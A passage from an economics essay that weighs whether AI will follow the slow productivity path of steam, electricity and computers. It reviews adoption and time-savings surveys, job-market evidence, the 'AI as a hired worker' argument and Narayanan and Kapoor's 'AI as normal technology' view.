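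Bekar and colleagues point out that the inventor of a household appliance need not cite electricity, and that much of the redesign of factories around motors involved no patents. The data also left out computers and communications. These are strong objections, and it would be odd to conclude from citations that electricity had few uses. But they also argue that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology can almost never prove that it lacks them, because later research might find them. If so, a forecaster has little protection against people adding technologies to the list of general-purpose technologies to suit their argument.

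In 2014, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou found only modest productivity gains from electricity. They argued that the theory of general-purpose technologies either describes a class that does not exist or repeats truisms about big inventions. Bekar and colleagues reply that a productivity surge is inevitable only in the theory's early models. That reply may save the theory, but it weakens the base rate. Electricity is the standard example of a large but delayed productivity gain, and economists disagree about how large the gain was.

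### Choosing the cases afterwards

People usually call something a general-purpose technology after it has succeeded. Bekar and colleagues say computers and the internet surprised people by spreading so widely, while hydrogen fuel cells seemed to have similar potential but have not become efficient enough. A list of successes leaves out cases like fuel cells, so it cannot show how often promising technologies fail or stall.

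The short list of steam, electricity and computers may also be biased towards slow technologies. David studied electricity because he wanted a precedent for the disappointing productivity of the computer age. A widely used technology that had raised productivity without delay would not have given him one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve promising technologies appear. Four never pay off, four pay off after 15 years and four after 50. A historian interested in puzzling delays studies only the four slowest and reports a wait of 50 years. Another studies all eight successes and reports an average of 32.5. Someone assessing a thirteenth technology, with no way to tell which group it will join, should give each outcome a one-in-three chance. The first historian's sample would lead them to overestimate the wait if the technology succeeds, and both samples would overstate its chance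 of success because they leave out the failures.

### When the clock starts

Even if economists agreed on the cases, they could get very different estimates of how long the gains took by choosing different starting dates. The table uses 1850 as the date of visible gains for steam in Britain, 1919 for electricity in American factories and 1995 for computers in American business. Each cell gives a starting date and the number of years from then until the gains.

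| Clock starts at | Steam | Electricity | Computers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1712: 138 years | 1867: 52 years | 1945: 50 years | 80 years |
| First product suited to many businesses | 1780: 70 years | 1885: 34 years | 1971: 24 years | 43 years |
| Half of users | 1830: 20 years | 1919: none | 1997: −2 years | 6 years |

The invention dates are those of Newcomen's engine, the practical dynamo and early electronic computers. The next row uses the dates of engines that could turn machinery, Sprague's motor and Intel's microprocessor. For steam, "half of users" means about half of all power; for electricity, it means half of factory drive capacity; and for computers, it means half of workers. The negative figure for computers means that productivity growth recovered two years before half of American workers used a computer.

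Many of these dates are debatable. Mainframe computers could already predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election, and counting from then would lengthen the middle figure for computers from 24 years to 43. The end dates are just as debatable, since studies of individual counties and mills found gains from electricity well before the national surge.

AI has the same problem. Adding the 80-year average wait from invention to the date of Newell and Simon's 1958 report on the General Problem Solver puts the payoff in 2038. If ChatGPT, released in 2022, was the first product suited to many businesses, adding the 43-year wait from that stage puts the payoff in 2065. Both dates come from the same three histories, and they differ by 27 years only because they count from different stages.

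### What three cases can support

These averages should not serve as a central estimate for AI, but the cases might still suggest a range. If AI's wait comes from the same distribution as the other three, and nothing else is known about its speed, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in length. The other three waits ranged from 24 to 70 years, counting from the first widely useful product. AI therefore has only an even chance of falling within that range, with a one-in-four chance of a shorter wait and a one-in-four chance of a longer one.

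This calculation gives the historical record too much weight, because the cases are not independent. Steam turbines made electricity cheap, computers run on electricity, and two of the three histories come from the same country. If they amount to only two independent cases, the chance that AI falls between them drops to one in three. The calculation also assumes that AI belongs in the same class as these technologies, which is the point in dispute.

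The waits get shorter, from 70 years to 34 and then 24, but three different numbers in random order would run from longest to shortest one time in six. Comin and Hobijn's larger sample makes a real trend more likely, though only in how long technologies take to arrive.

How fast we should expect AI to spread depends on the reference class, as Comin's *How will AI affect the economy?* shows. He argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, should spread slowly because people must first develop many applications for it. Household demand for electricity, for example, stayed low until the radio, the washing machine and the refrigerator were available, about four decades after Edison's light bulb. But he also writes that AI "will surely diffuse faster than any technology we have experienced", because newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Both expectations could be right if AI reaches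 users quickly and raises productivity late. Comin gives no date for the productivity gains, and the historical record does not show how late they would come.

Comin's essay is more useful where he discusses AI itself. He expects applications to take longer than they did for earlier technologies, partly because neural networks need more data than most businesses have. A bank, for example, would need records on several million borrowers to predict defaults better than its existing models do. This argument is good for a system that someone must train separately for each job, but weaker for a general problem-solver. A forecaster can check how much new data a given use of AI needs.

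The histories are most useful for suggesting what to check. Lasers could be used in existing shops and hospitals, while electric motors brought their full benefit only in new factories. To estimate the delay for AI in a particular industry, a forecaster should find out what the industry would have to build, learn or get permission for, and how much of that work AI could do.

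## Language models since 2022

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, draft documents and write software. OpenAI brought the technology to the general public in November 2022 with ChatGPT. By the spring of 2026 about 45% of American workers used generative AI (language models and similar systems that produce images, sound and other material) in their jobs. Computers did not reach that share of workers until about 1993. But generative AI assisted with only about 6% of working hours, and its effects on earnings and employment are still hard to find in official data.

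If language models spread the way electricity and computing did, early use would be wide and the measured effect small. The same pattern would appear if the models were useful for only a few things.

### The three criteria

In 2025, Baily and colleagues tested generative AI against the economists' three criteria for a general-purpose technology, using business surveys, job advertisements and studies of four industries (information, health care, finance and electricity). They found strong evidence that the technology keeps improving and somewhat weaker evidence that it leads its users to make further inventions. It was hardest to argue that the technology had met the remaining criterion, wide adoption.

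A developer can get better results by buying more computing power, so a better model does not by itself prove improvement in the economic sense. Baily and colleagues therefore looked for improvement at a given cost. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The price of computing power on Nvidia's graphics chips, which do most of the computing, fell by an average of 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. This is much the same kind of evidence as the falling price of computer memory, and it is just as convincing.

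Their examples of further invention include assistants for programmers, software that turns a doctor's dictation into clinical notes, and connections between language models and robots. Some of the examples predate recent language models, so they are partly the result of earlier kinds of machine learning. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, was already using AI to review contracts in 2017.

The reported share of American firms using AI rose from about 9% in the 2025 paper to 17% in the published version, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, partly because the survey question changed. Yet they became more cautious, finding "suggestive evidence" that generative AI was a general-purpose technology where they had found "substantial evidence" in 2025. One reason they give is that past growth already includes the gains from earlier computing.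 If those gains are fading, generative AI will have to replace them before it can raise growth.

None of this tests whether a language model can solve unfamiliar problems. Baily and colleagues report that AI systems have matched people on one benchmark after another, but they use this as a sign of progress. They write that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "not a precondition" for generative AI to be a general-purpose technology. They are right that the criteria for a general-purpose technology do not require AGI, but they also think that generative AI's effect on productivity can be forecast without predicting when AGI will arrive. That is doubtful if more capable models can help firms develop complements faster.

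### Job advertisements and task ratings

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used online job advertisements from before ChatGPT's release to ask whether machine learning could be a general-purpose technology. Such advertisements can show how many industries want a particular skill. The answer was not clear-cut, and in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb still thought AI might be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of computing, one aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

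Job advertisements are a worse guide to the spread of language models. Baily and colleagues report that by May 2026, 7% of American job advertisements mentioned AI skills, as did 31% in the information sector. In their 2025 paper, they took a low overall share as a sign that firms were cautious. But a firm doesn't need to hire a specialist if its existing staff can type a request in English, so the technology could spread widely without appearing in many advertisements.

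Tyna Eloundou and her co-authors instead used job descriptions to judge which tasks language models might affect. According to Esposito and Zhang's summary, about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Economists call this potential effect exposure. Exposure comes closer to measuring problem-solving than a survey of users does, because it concerns what a model could do. But these estimates are based on descriptions of work rather than tests of how well a model does the jobs.

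Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared several such exposure scores with actual use. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations. The workers marked which tasks they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations.

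A model's abilities only partly determine how much people use it. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), a summary by the same economists, exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 16.8% do. Special education teachers use it about twice as much as predicted, at 70.9%. Medical secretaries handle private records, which their employers may not allow them to put into a chatbot. Teachers have more freedom to decide how to prepare a lesson.

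### A tool for inventing

Baily and colleagues also asked whether generative AI is an invention in the method of inventing. Their older examples include the telescope, the compound microscope, the printing press and the corporate laboratory. A technology of this kind makes research cheaper, so it can keep raising growth after everyone has adopted it. It can do this without general intelligence, as the microscope did.

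In research, generative AI can fill in missing parts of an astronomer's image, find patterns in large collections of text, simulate a drug or material before anyone makes it, and draft literature reviews and grant applications. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors. Scientists and programmers also account for far more conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, than would be expected from their numbers.

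These figures show that researchers use AI, but not that research goes faster. Patents are even weaker evidence. The number of AI-related patents in the United States rose by about half from 2018, but it had reached that level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The total also includes inventions about AI, which were not necessarily made with its help.

Early drafts of the 2025 paper cited a study in which generative AI had greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. Baily and colleagues removed the citation after the study author's institution questioned whether the work was genuine, and wrote that credible evidence on the subject would be timely. The claim that generative AI speeds up invention is therefore less well supported than the claim that it is a general-purpose technology, but it matters more for forecasting how long complements will take to develop.

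The paper's discussion of the board game Othello is the closest it comes to a test of problem-solving. In 2022 researchers trained a generative model on the game without giving it the rules, and found that it could play appropriately in a setting missing from its training data. They concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game. Others replied in 2024 that it had instead learned a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. Baily and colleagues consider the question crucial, because a scientist needs to find the laws behind the data. Results from a program trained on one game cannot settle whether systems trained on most of the internet form internal models or learn rules of thumb.

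### How far use has spread

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), estimates how much working time this use saves. Both come from a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

| Quarter | Workers using generative AI for their job | Working hours saved |
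|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 33.3% | – |
| October–December 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| April–June 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| October–December 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% |

Most users are not heavy users. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that 10% of workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from the end of 2025, in which half of workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily, and a Pew survey from September 2025, in which 21% of workers used AI for at least some of their work. These estimates differ, so no single figure should be treated as the level of adoption.

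Surveys of firms disagree even more. The Census Bureau first asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used it only for marketing or accounts. Esposito and Zhang report that the share answering yes to that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17%, mostly because of the new wording. AI use then grew to 24% of firms by October 2026.

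Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the bureau's data, found that 18% of all firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises that figure to 32%.

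Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that a survey of senior leaders from the same winter implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes such gaps mainly to surveys sampling different groups and counting different units. But the 32% and 78% figures are both weighted by employment, so the remaining difference must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions, or leaders who know more about AI in their firms or want to appear modern.

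Adoption is also shallow inside firms: 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Firms' plans have been a fairly good guide to their later use. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned early in 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched this. Most firms have modest plans and seem to be carrying them out.

### Compared with the computer and the internet

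Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from each technology's first usable product. They date the personal computer from the machines that went on sale in 1977, and computer use at work reached 46% in 1993, 16 years later. They date the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and 42% of workers used it by 2001, six years later. They date generative AI from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, and use reached 45% after seven years. By this count, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the computer.

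Counting from GPT-2 makes AI's spread look slow, because few people outside AI research ever used that model. AI took three and a half years counting from ChatGPT, while the computer took 12 counting from IBM's personal computer in 1981. AI has spread much faster than the computer by either count, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date.

None of these figures measures how much people used the technology. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that computers and the internet cost more and needed more infrastructure. Firms in 1985 had to buy a machine for each desk, but by 2023 they already had the computers and internet connections needed to use language models.

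### Time, profits and jobs

Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. By spring 2026 these estimated savings amounted to 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.4% eighteen months earlier. If the estimates were accurate, and workers put all the time they saved into equally valuable work, the increase would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Using growth accounting, economists attribute less than half that amount to computers in the 1980s.

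Both conditions are doubtful. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken, they may not spend the saved time working, and a colleague may have to correct the AI's mistakes. The survey also understates some savings, because its highest answer was "more than 4" hours and it misses work that a firm has automated completely.

AI saves substantial time on the tasks it is used for. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, AI assisted with 6.3% of working hours in the spring of 2026. If the same work would have taken another 2.2% of working hours without AI, then AI cut the time by about a quarter. The total saving is small because people use AI for little of their work. If they saved a quarter of the time on half their work, total hours would fall by 12.5%.

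The evidence on profits is similar. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the consultancy McKinsey that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Yet three out of four business leaders in a Knowledge at Wharton (2025) report saw positive returns on their investments in generative AI. Both findings can be true. If a company that earns $500 million a year spends $1 million on an AI assistant for its lawyers and saves $1.2 million, it makes a 20% return but raises its earnings by only 0.04%. Executives also have a reason to call spending they approved a success.

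Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers using administrative data and, according to Esposito and Zhang, found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This is good evidence against a large early change in pay or hours, but weaker evidence about output, since a salaried employee who finishes a report an hour early still has the same pay and contracted hours.

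Employment among young workers shows signs of change. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a private tracker using the same design, the gap was 20% by August 2026. But the tracker also showed that firms that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than those that had not.

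The effect disappears across whole industries. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries through the first quarter of 2026. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average, establishments that existed before ChatGPT lost an extra 1.1% of their 2019 employment. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The St. Louis Fed, which has surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, also found no evidence linking AI adoption to job losses at the industry level.

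### A J-curve or a technology of limited use?

If generative AI is following a productivity J-curve, measured output should lag behind use for now and catch up later. If its usefulness is limited, many people should still be using it, because it costs little to try and is good for a few tasks such as drafting an email, but measured output would never catch up.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, an improvement in AI that reaches every firm at once cuts paid working hours by 4.6%, a drop that would be obvious. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most about a quarter of a percent before they recover, which is too small to see in payroll data. The absence of job losses therefore rules out a sudden, large effect but not a gradual one.

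Differences in use among people who do the same work are more revealing. Bick and colleagues found that in four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but that no task had a rate above 70%. The rate was 61% for reading documents to gather technical information, the most common use. If a language model can help one analyst read technical documents, it can probably help another who does the same work. The technology's limits therefore don't easily explain why only one of them uses it, although the benefit might be too small for some people to bother.

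Learning seems to explain part of the difference. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs gave them an obvious use for it were more likely to use it outside work too. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers learn the tool once, where the benefit is clear, and then apply it elsewhere. Experienced users may use it for more tasks because keen people started earlier, but that is a weaker explanation for the link between people's jobs and their use at home. If learning is the cause, people will use it for more tasks as they gain experience.

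The time saved per hour of AI-assisted work has hardly changed, which is weak evidence against a J-curve. Users saved between 20 and 24 minutes per assisted hour around the end of 2024 and about 21 minutes in the spring of 2026. Total time saved rose because people used AI for more hours. If firms were redesigning their work around AI and starting to benefit, each assisted hour should have become more productive, as happened when factory owners rebuilt around electric motors. The evidence is weak because new users may be less skilled and may have brought down the average.

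The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of work. Workers reported no use of AI for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients, and only 5.3% of animal caretakers used it at work. Language models on a screen are of limited use for such work, and more time will not change that. Delayed learning and reorganisation are the better explanation for office work, where use varies widely between people with the same tasks.

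### Does easy access shorten the delay?

In his exchange with Hanson, McAfee predicted that generative AI would spread faster than older technologies because it is delivered over the internet and used in plain language. He was right about how quickly people would start using it. They can open a language model in a web browser, and Baily and colleagues suggest that employees may do so without their employer's knowledge.

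Ease of use sped up only the simpler uses of the early commercial internet. Agrawal and colleagues re-examined a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Businesses in small towns were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to adopt uses that needed little expertise, such as email and web browsing, probably because distant firms had more to gain from cheap communication. Big-city businesses were ahead in adopting uses that needed considerable expertise, such as software for managing a company's resources or its customers.

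Hospitals had a similar experience with electronic medical records. Those in cities with many health technology workers cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adopting the system, and had seen little benefit.

Internet delivery mostly removes one of the four causes of delay, the wait for durable equipment, at least for office workers. Plain language reduces the amount people have to learn before they start. But a medical secretary still needs permission to share a patient's records, and a bank still has to work out how to reorganise its lending department. Immaturity also remains a problem wherever a worker has to check every answer, because the checking uses up some of the time saved. Hanson's reply that adding economic value takes much more than easy access fits the evidence so far, including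 the 6% of hours.

But a language model, unlike email, can also give advice. A small-town business can now ask one how to set up a customer database, and so may get some of the expertise that used to be concentrated in cities. The best evidence that this matters comes from new firms. Esposito and Zhang cite one study that measured how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by more than 10% in the industries where AI could help most. Another study, using a similar measure, found an increase of about 20%.

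If these estimates are right, language models are already helping people build complements, because new firms can design their work around AI from the beginning. But through early 2026, new establishments in industries highly exposed to AI created no more jobs than those in comparable industries. A founder with a language model can write a business plan and a working program in a week, but may still need months to find customers, obtain approvals and hire the first employee.

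## AI as a hired worker, and the reply that it is a normal technology

A firm may need years to reorganise around its first computers, but it can usually put an experienced bookkeeper to work within weeks. Some writers think hiring is the better guide to how a general problem-solving AI would spread. If they are right, steam, electricity and computing are the wrong comparisons, and firms' slow progress with language models needs another explanation.

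### The immigrant comparison

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, which includes machines. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) objects that this habit leads them to expect AGI to behave like a machine merely because it isn't flesh and blood. By AGI he means a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, doing research or learning a new skill. He stresses that nothing like this exists yet.

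Byrnes asks anyone who expects a long delay to explain how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans manage to integrate into the economy immediately". He says AGI will be able to do whatever those immigrants do to integrate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this question with approval. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI systems that were truly like "humans on a server" would spread very quickly because they would be easier to hire than people. A new one could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that was happy with one AI worker could start another copy. Companies already hire people all the time, so Patel sees no reason why hiring AI workers,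 which would be easier, should take decades.

### Slow use as a sign of missing ability

Patel then argues that if today's models could do what skilled employees do, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them. Since firms are spending far less, he concludes that the models must lack the ability. He dismisses the usual explanation for the low spending, that technology takes a long time to diffuse, as "cope".

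His figures exaggerate the gap. He says that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude too low. If the wages total $30 trillion, that implies revenue of $3 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited in the August 2026 Reuters report *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. That is about one five-hundredth of the wages, a gap still wide enough to support his argument, but it has been closing quickly.

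Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that it would not be worth building one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the laboratory's next small task, when a human assistant would learn both from a few corrections.

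He finds further evidence in AI companies' spending on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A model that learned as people do wouldn't have to rehearse every program it might need.

Patel therefore rejects the historical lag as a guide to general problem-solvers, and he also denies that the systems now on sale are general problem-solvers. In the short term, he and Hanson expect similarly modest effects. But if someone built a system that could learn a job the way a person does, Hanson would still expect decades of reorganisation, while Patel would expect firms to start using it almost straight away.

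If Patel is right about today's models, firms have never been able to buy a general problem-solver. In that case, the models' slow adoption in offices is not evidence that a general problem-solver would also spread slowly, but nobody has seen one spread quickly either.

Gaps in AI models' abilities can't fully explain their slow adoption, because people who do the same tasks and have access to the same models differ widely in how much they use them.

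Patel's argument also risks being circular. He defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He admits that if he had seen Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, five years earlier, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. When it did not, he concluded that work requires more kinds of ability than he had realised. That may well be true, but if slow spread always counts as proof that a system is not general, no one could ever observe a general system spreading slowly. To avoid this, someone has to test the system's ability separately from its spread, for instance by giving it a new employee's instructions and access and seeing how it performs after a month.

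Patel expects the missing ability to arrive gradually. He thinks a company will soon release something it calls continual learning, rivals will copy it, and matching people may take another five to ten years. On this view, AI would take a decade or more to spread through the economy even if firms adopted each improvement promptly.

### Jobs that already fit people

The best reason to take the hiring comparison seriously is that offices are already designed for people, whereas electric motors brought their full benefit only in factories rebuilt around them. Job descriptions, training manuals, e-mail accounts, supervisors, probation periods and standard contracts all help a new hire become useful. A system that could do everything an employee does at a desk could use most of these as they are. Hanson's premise that AI needs new complementary capital would then be partly false, because firms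 would already own the capital.

This depends on the system being able to do nearly the whole job. Suppose that an insurance clerk's job consists of 20 kinds of task and that an AI system can do 18 of them. The insurer can't simply replace the clerk with the system. Someone has to work out which cases it should pass on, build a way of passing them on, and create a new job for the person who receives them. This kind of reorganisation took firms years with computers. If the system can do all 20 tasks, including asking a supervisor when it is unsure, the insurer can leave the job as it is, so the last two tasks may account for most of the reorganisation.

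Adoption could therefore be slow while AI systems can do most but not all of a job, then speed up sharply once they can do all of it. If so, extending the earlier trend would badly underestimate later adoption.

A firm that put AI systems into existing jobs would miss the gains from redesigning the work. The first electric factories missed those gains too, but they could save only on power, which was a small part of their costs. Wages are a far larger share of most firms' costs, so replacing workers with AI could have a large effect on the economy even without redesigning the work.

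Some arrangements for employees would not carry over to AI systems. A doctor can hold a licence, an employee can sign a confidentiality agreement, and a court can punish either of them. Someone else would have to take responsibility for what an AI system did. In jobs where legal responsibility matters most, firms would still have to wait for new rules, however well the system did the work.

### How quickly immigrants really find their place

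Byrnes assumes that skilled immigrants integrate "immediately". Economists have studied several large and sudden waves of immigration, and how quickly the immigrants integrated depends on whether integrating means finding any job or one that uses their skills.

Between May and September 1980, about 125,000 Cubans sailed from the port of Mariel to the United States. Roughly half settled in Miami, where they increased the labour force by about 7%. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990), David Card found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of the city's less-skilled workers. George Borjas disputed this in 2017, estimating that the relative wages of the least educated men fell by 10 to 30%. Other economists have since attributed his result to changes in the sample of the survey he used.

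Card suggested that Miami coped so well because it had already adjusted to large waves of immigrants over the previous two decades. If he is right, the city had built the complements earlier, so it is not a clear example of a city absorbing newcomers without preparation.

The Soviet Jews who moved to Israel after the Soviet Union relaxed its emigration rules are a better match for Byrnes's question, because many of them were engineers, doctors and other professionals. They increased Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994. In *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, Rachel Friedberg (2001) found that wages grew more slowly in the occupations that more immigrants entered. But immigrants might have ended up in occupations that were already doing badly. When she used their jobs before the move to account for this, she found no harm to Israeli workers.

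Card and Friedberg mainly studied how immigration affected the people who were already there. In *On the Wage Growth of Immigrants* (2004), Zvi Eckstein and Yoram Weiss followed the immigrants' own pay in Israel from 1990 to 2000. At first, employers paid them nothing extra for the education and experience they brought with them. The reward for those skills rose over the following years, as immigrants learned Hebrew and moved into better jobs, but their average wages did not catch up with those of comparable Israelis. Many trained engineers joined the economy quickly but began with unskilled work, and for years employers made little use of what they knew.

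Immigrants who have already adapted to the country do better. Noahpinion's *Roundup 86* quotes a study by Kwon, Lee and Monras of a 2016 change in American rules that let foreign science and engineering graduates stay and work for longer after their studies. Areas more exposed to the change gained skilled immigrants, new firms and more demand for skilled American workers. These immigrants had studied in America, so employers could recognise their degrees. They also needed the government's permission to stay, which the new rules gave them.

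AI systems would share only some of the Soviet engineers' difficulties. They can already use the language and have been trained on a great deal of text about how businesses work. Thousands of engineers each had to persuade an employer that a Soviet degree was worth something, whereas employers could learn something about every copy of an AI system by testing one. But an engineer would remember a correction from her first week, and today's models often would not retain it. Licensing rules could also delay AI systems for longer than they delayed immigrant doctors, who only had to qualify under an existing procedure.

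The comparison is weakest on scale. Increases of 7% and 12% were very large for immigration, but firms might want to run more AI workers than there are people, and these studies cannot show how an economy would cope with a workforce that doubled in a year. Copies of an AI would also share the same faults, so the same mistake could occur in thousands of offices on the same day. And unlike an immigrant, each additional AI worker needs chips and electricity to run.

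### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered the idea of AI as a ready-made worker before Patel wrote. They set out their general view in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will affect the world as other powerful technologies have, through a long series of steps in which people have to make choices, and that its economic effects will take decades. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity.

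In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users then learn what they can do with the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so removing one limit does not remove the others.

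Invention slows wherever a system has to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers needed road trials to collect data for the next version of the software. Waymo's driverless taxis once kept honking at one another at night after crowding into a parking lot.

Turning a model into a product takes time because a system that can do a task is not necessarily reliable enough to sell. If an AI system gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time. Developers also have to help users catch mistakes, and the way to do this differs between industries. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute part of AI code editors' success to screens that let programmers check the generated code at several levels of detail.

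Users learn slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions adapt less predictably, because many people may have to agree on a change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic controllers still depend on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though everyone can see how much the delay costs. They conclude that the barriers to diffusion "won't be overcome through capability improvement".

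Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no laboratory test can show whether AI outperforms people at their jobs also bears on diffusion. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI could replace one depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large medical experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not and will not allow this. If they are right, no improvement in the system would make it a medical researcher. They expect similar, less extreme obstacles in virtually every job. Since nobody can simulate all the complications of real work, they think we won't know whether a system could do most jobs until organisations have tried to use it widely.

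This leads them to doubt that AI systems will ever be "drop-in replacements" for workers. A business would still have to evaluate the system carefully and fit it into the company's procedures. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that a model might eventually learn to use new software with enough instructions from one user, but the next user would have to give it the same help, because the model doesn't change until its developer retrains it. They expect AI's effects to come through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks".

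Patel makes the same complaint about learning on the job. But he thinks solving this problem would remove most of the delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most of it would remain.

### Could AI do the integrating?

Their case is weakest where the barrier to adoption is skilled work. They mention that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and works directly with farmers, to set up uses such as personalised advice on pesticides. These engineers have to learn how a business operates, find the obstacles and build something that suits the business. This is all problem-solving, so a general problem-solver could do much of it.

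The same objection applies to one of Narayanan's own forecasts. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he predicts that developers will stop selling one standard program to many companies and will instead find out what each client needs, perhaps generating software for it on the spot. He expects this to take decades and says that the delay has little to do with how fast AI improves. But a more capable system would be better at finding out what a client needs and writing the software, and would do both more cheaply, so faster progress in AI would seem likely to shorten the delay.

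Air traffic control is a much stronger example for the view that AI is a normal technology. Engineers could design a better system, but many organisations have to agree on the change, pay for it and keep aircraft safe while it happens. Even if AI produced a better plan, it could not make the organisations accept it.

The medical example shows less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Human researchers also need an ethics committee's approval, volunteers and usually a hospital before they can experiment on people. An AI system could design the trial and analyse its results while a doctor applied for approval and took responsibility for the patients. The rules would still require a doctor, but one doctor might supervise ten trials instead of two.

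Their argument about evaluation is stronger. Firms hire people without knowing exactly how well they will perform, but they know roughly what kinds of mistake people make, and a probation period limits the harm. AI systems can succeed at difficult work and then fail at something easy, so a firm has less idea which mistakes to expect. A firm also has more reason to test an AI system carefully if it plans to run a thousand copies than it has to test a single clerk.

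Other critics object to the classification itself. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair point about logic, since we would expect slow early effects from an ordinary technology and also from an unusual one that isn't finished. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. Such systems would be AGI or close to it, so "normal" seems an odd word for them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the word describes how the technology spreads rather than what it can do. But then the label gives no independent reason to expect slow diffusion, and their case for it rests entirely on the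 speed limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because the view is about what happens after invention. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about how AI is used can count against the view. They accept that their claims will face a much harder test once AI agents have the abilities needed to transform particular fields, and they are developing an early warning system to detect when that happens.

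### Why current data may not settle it

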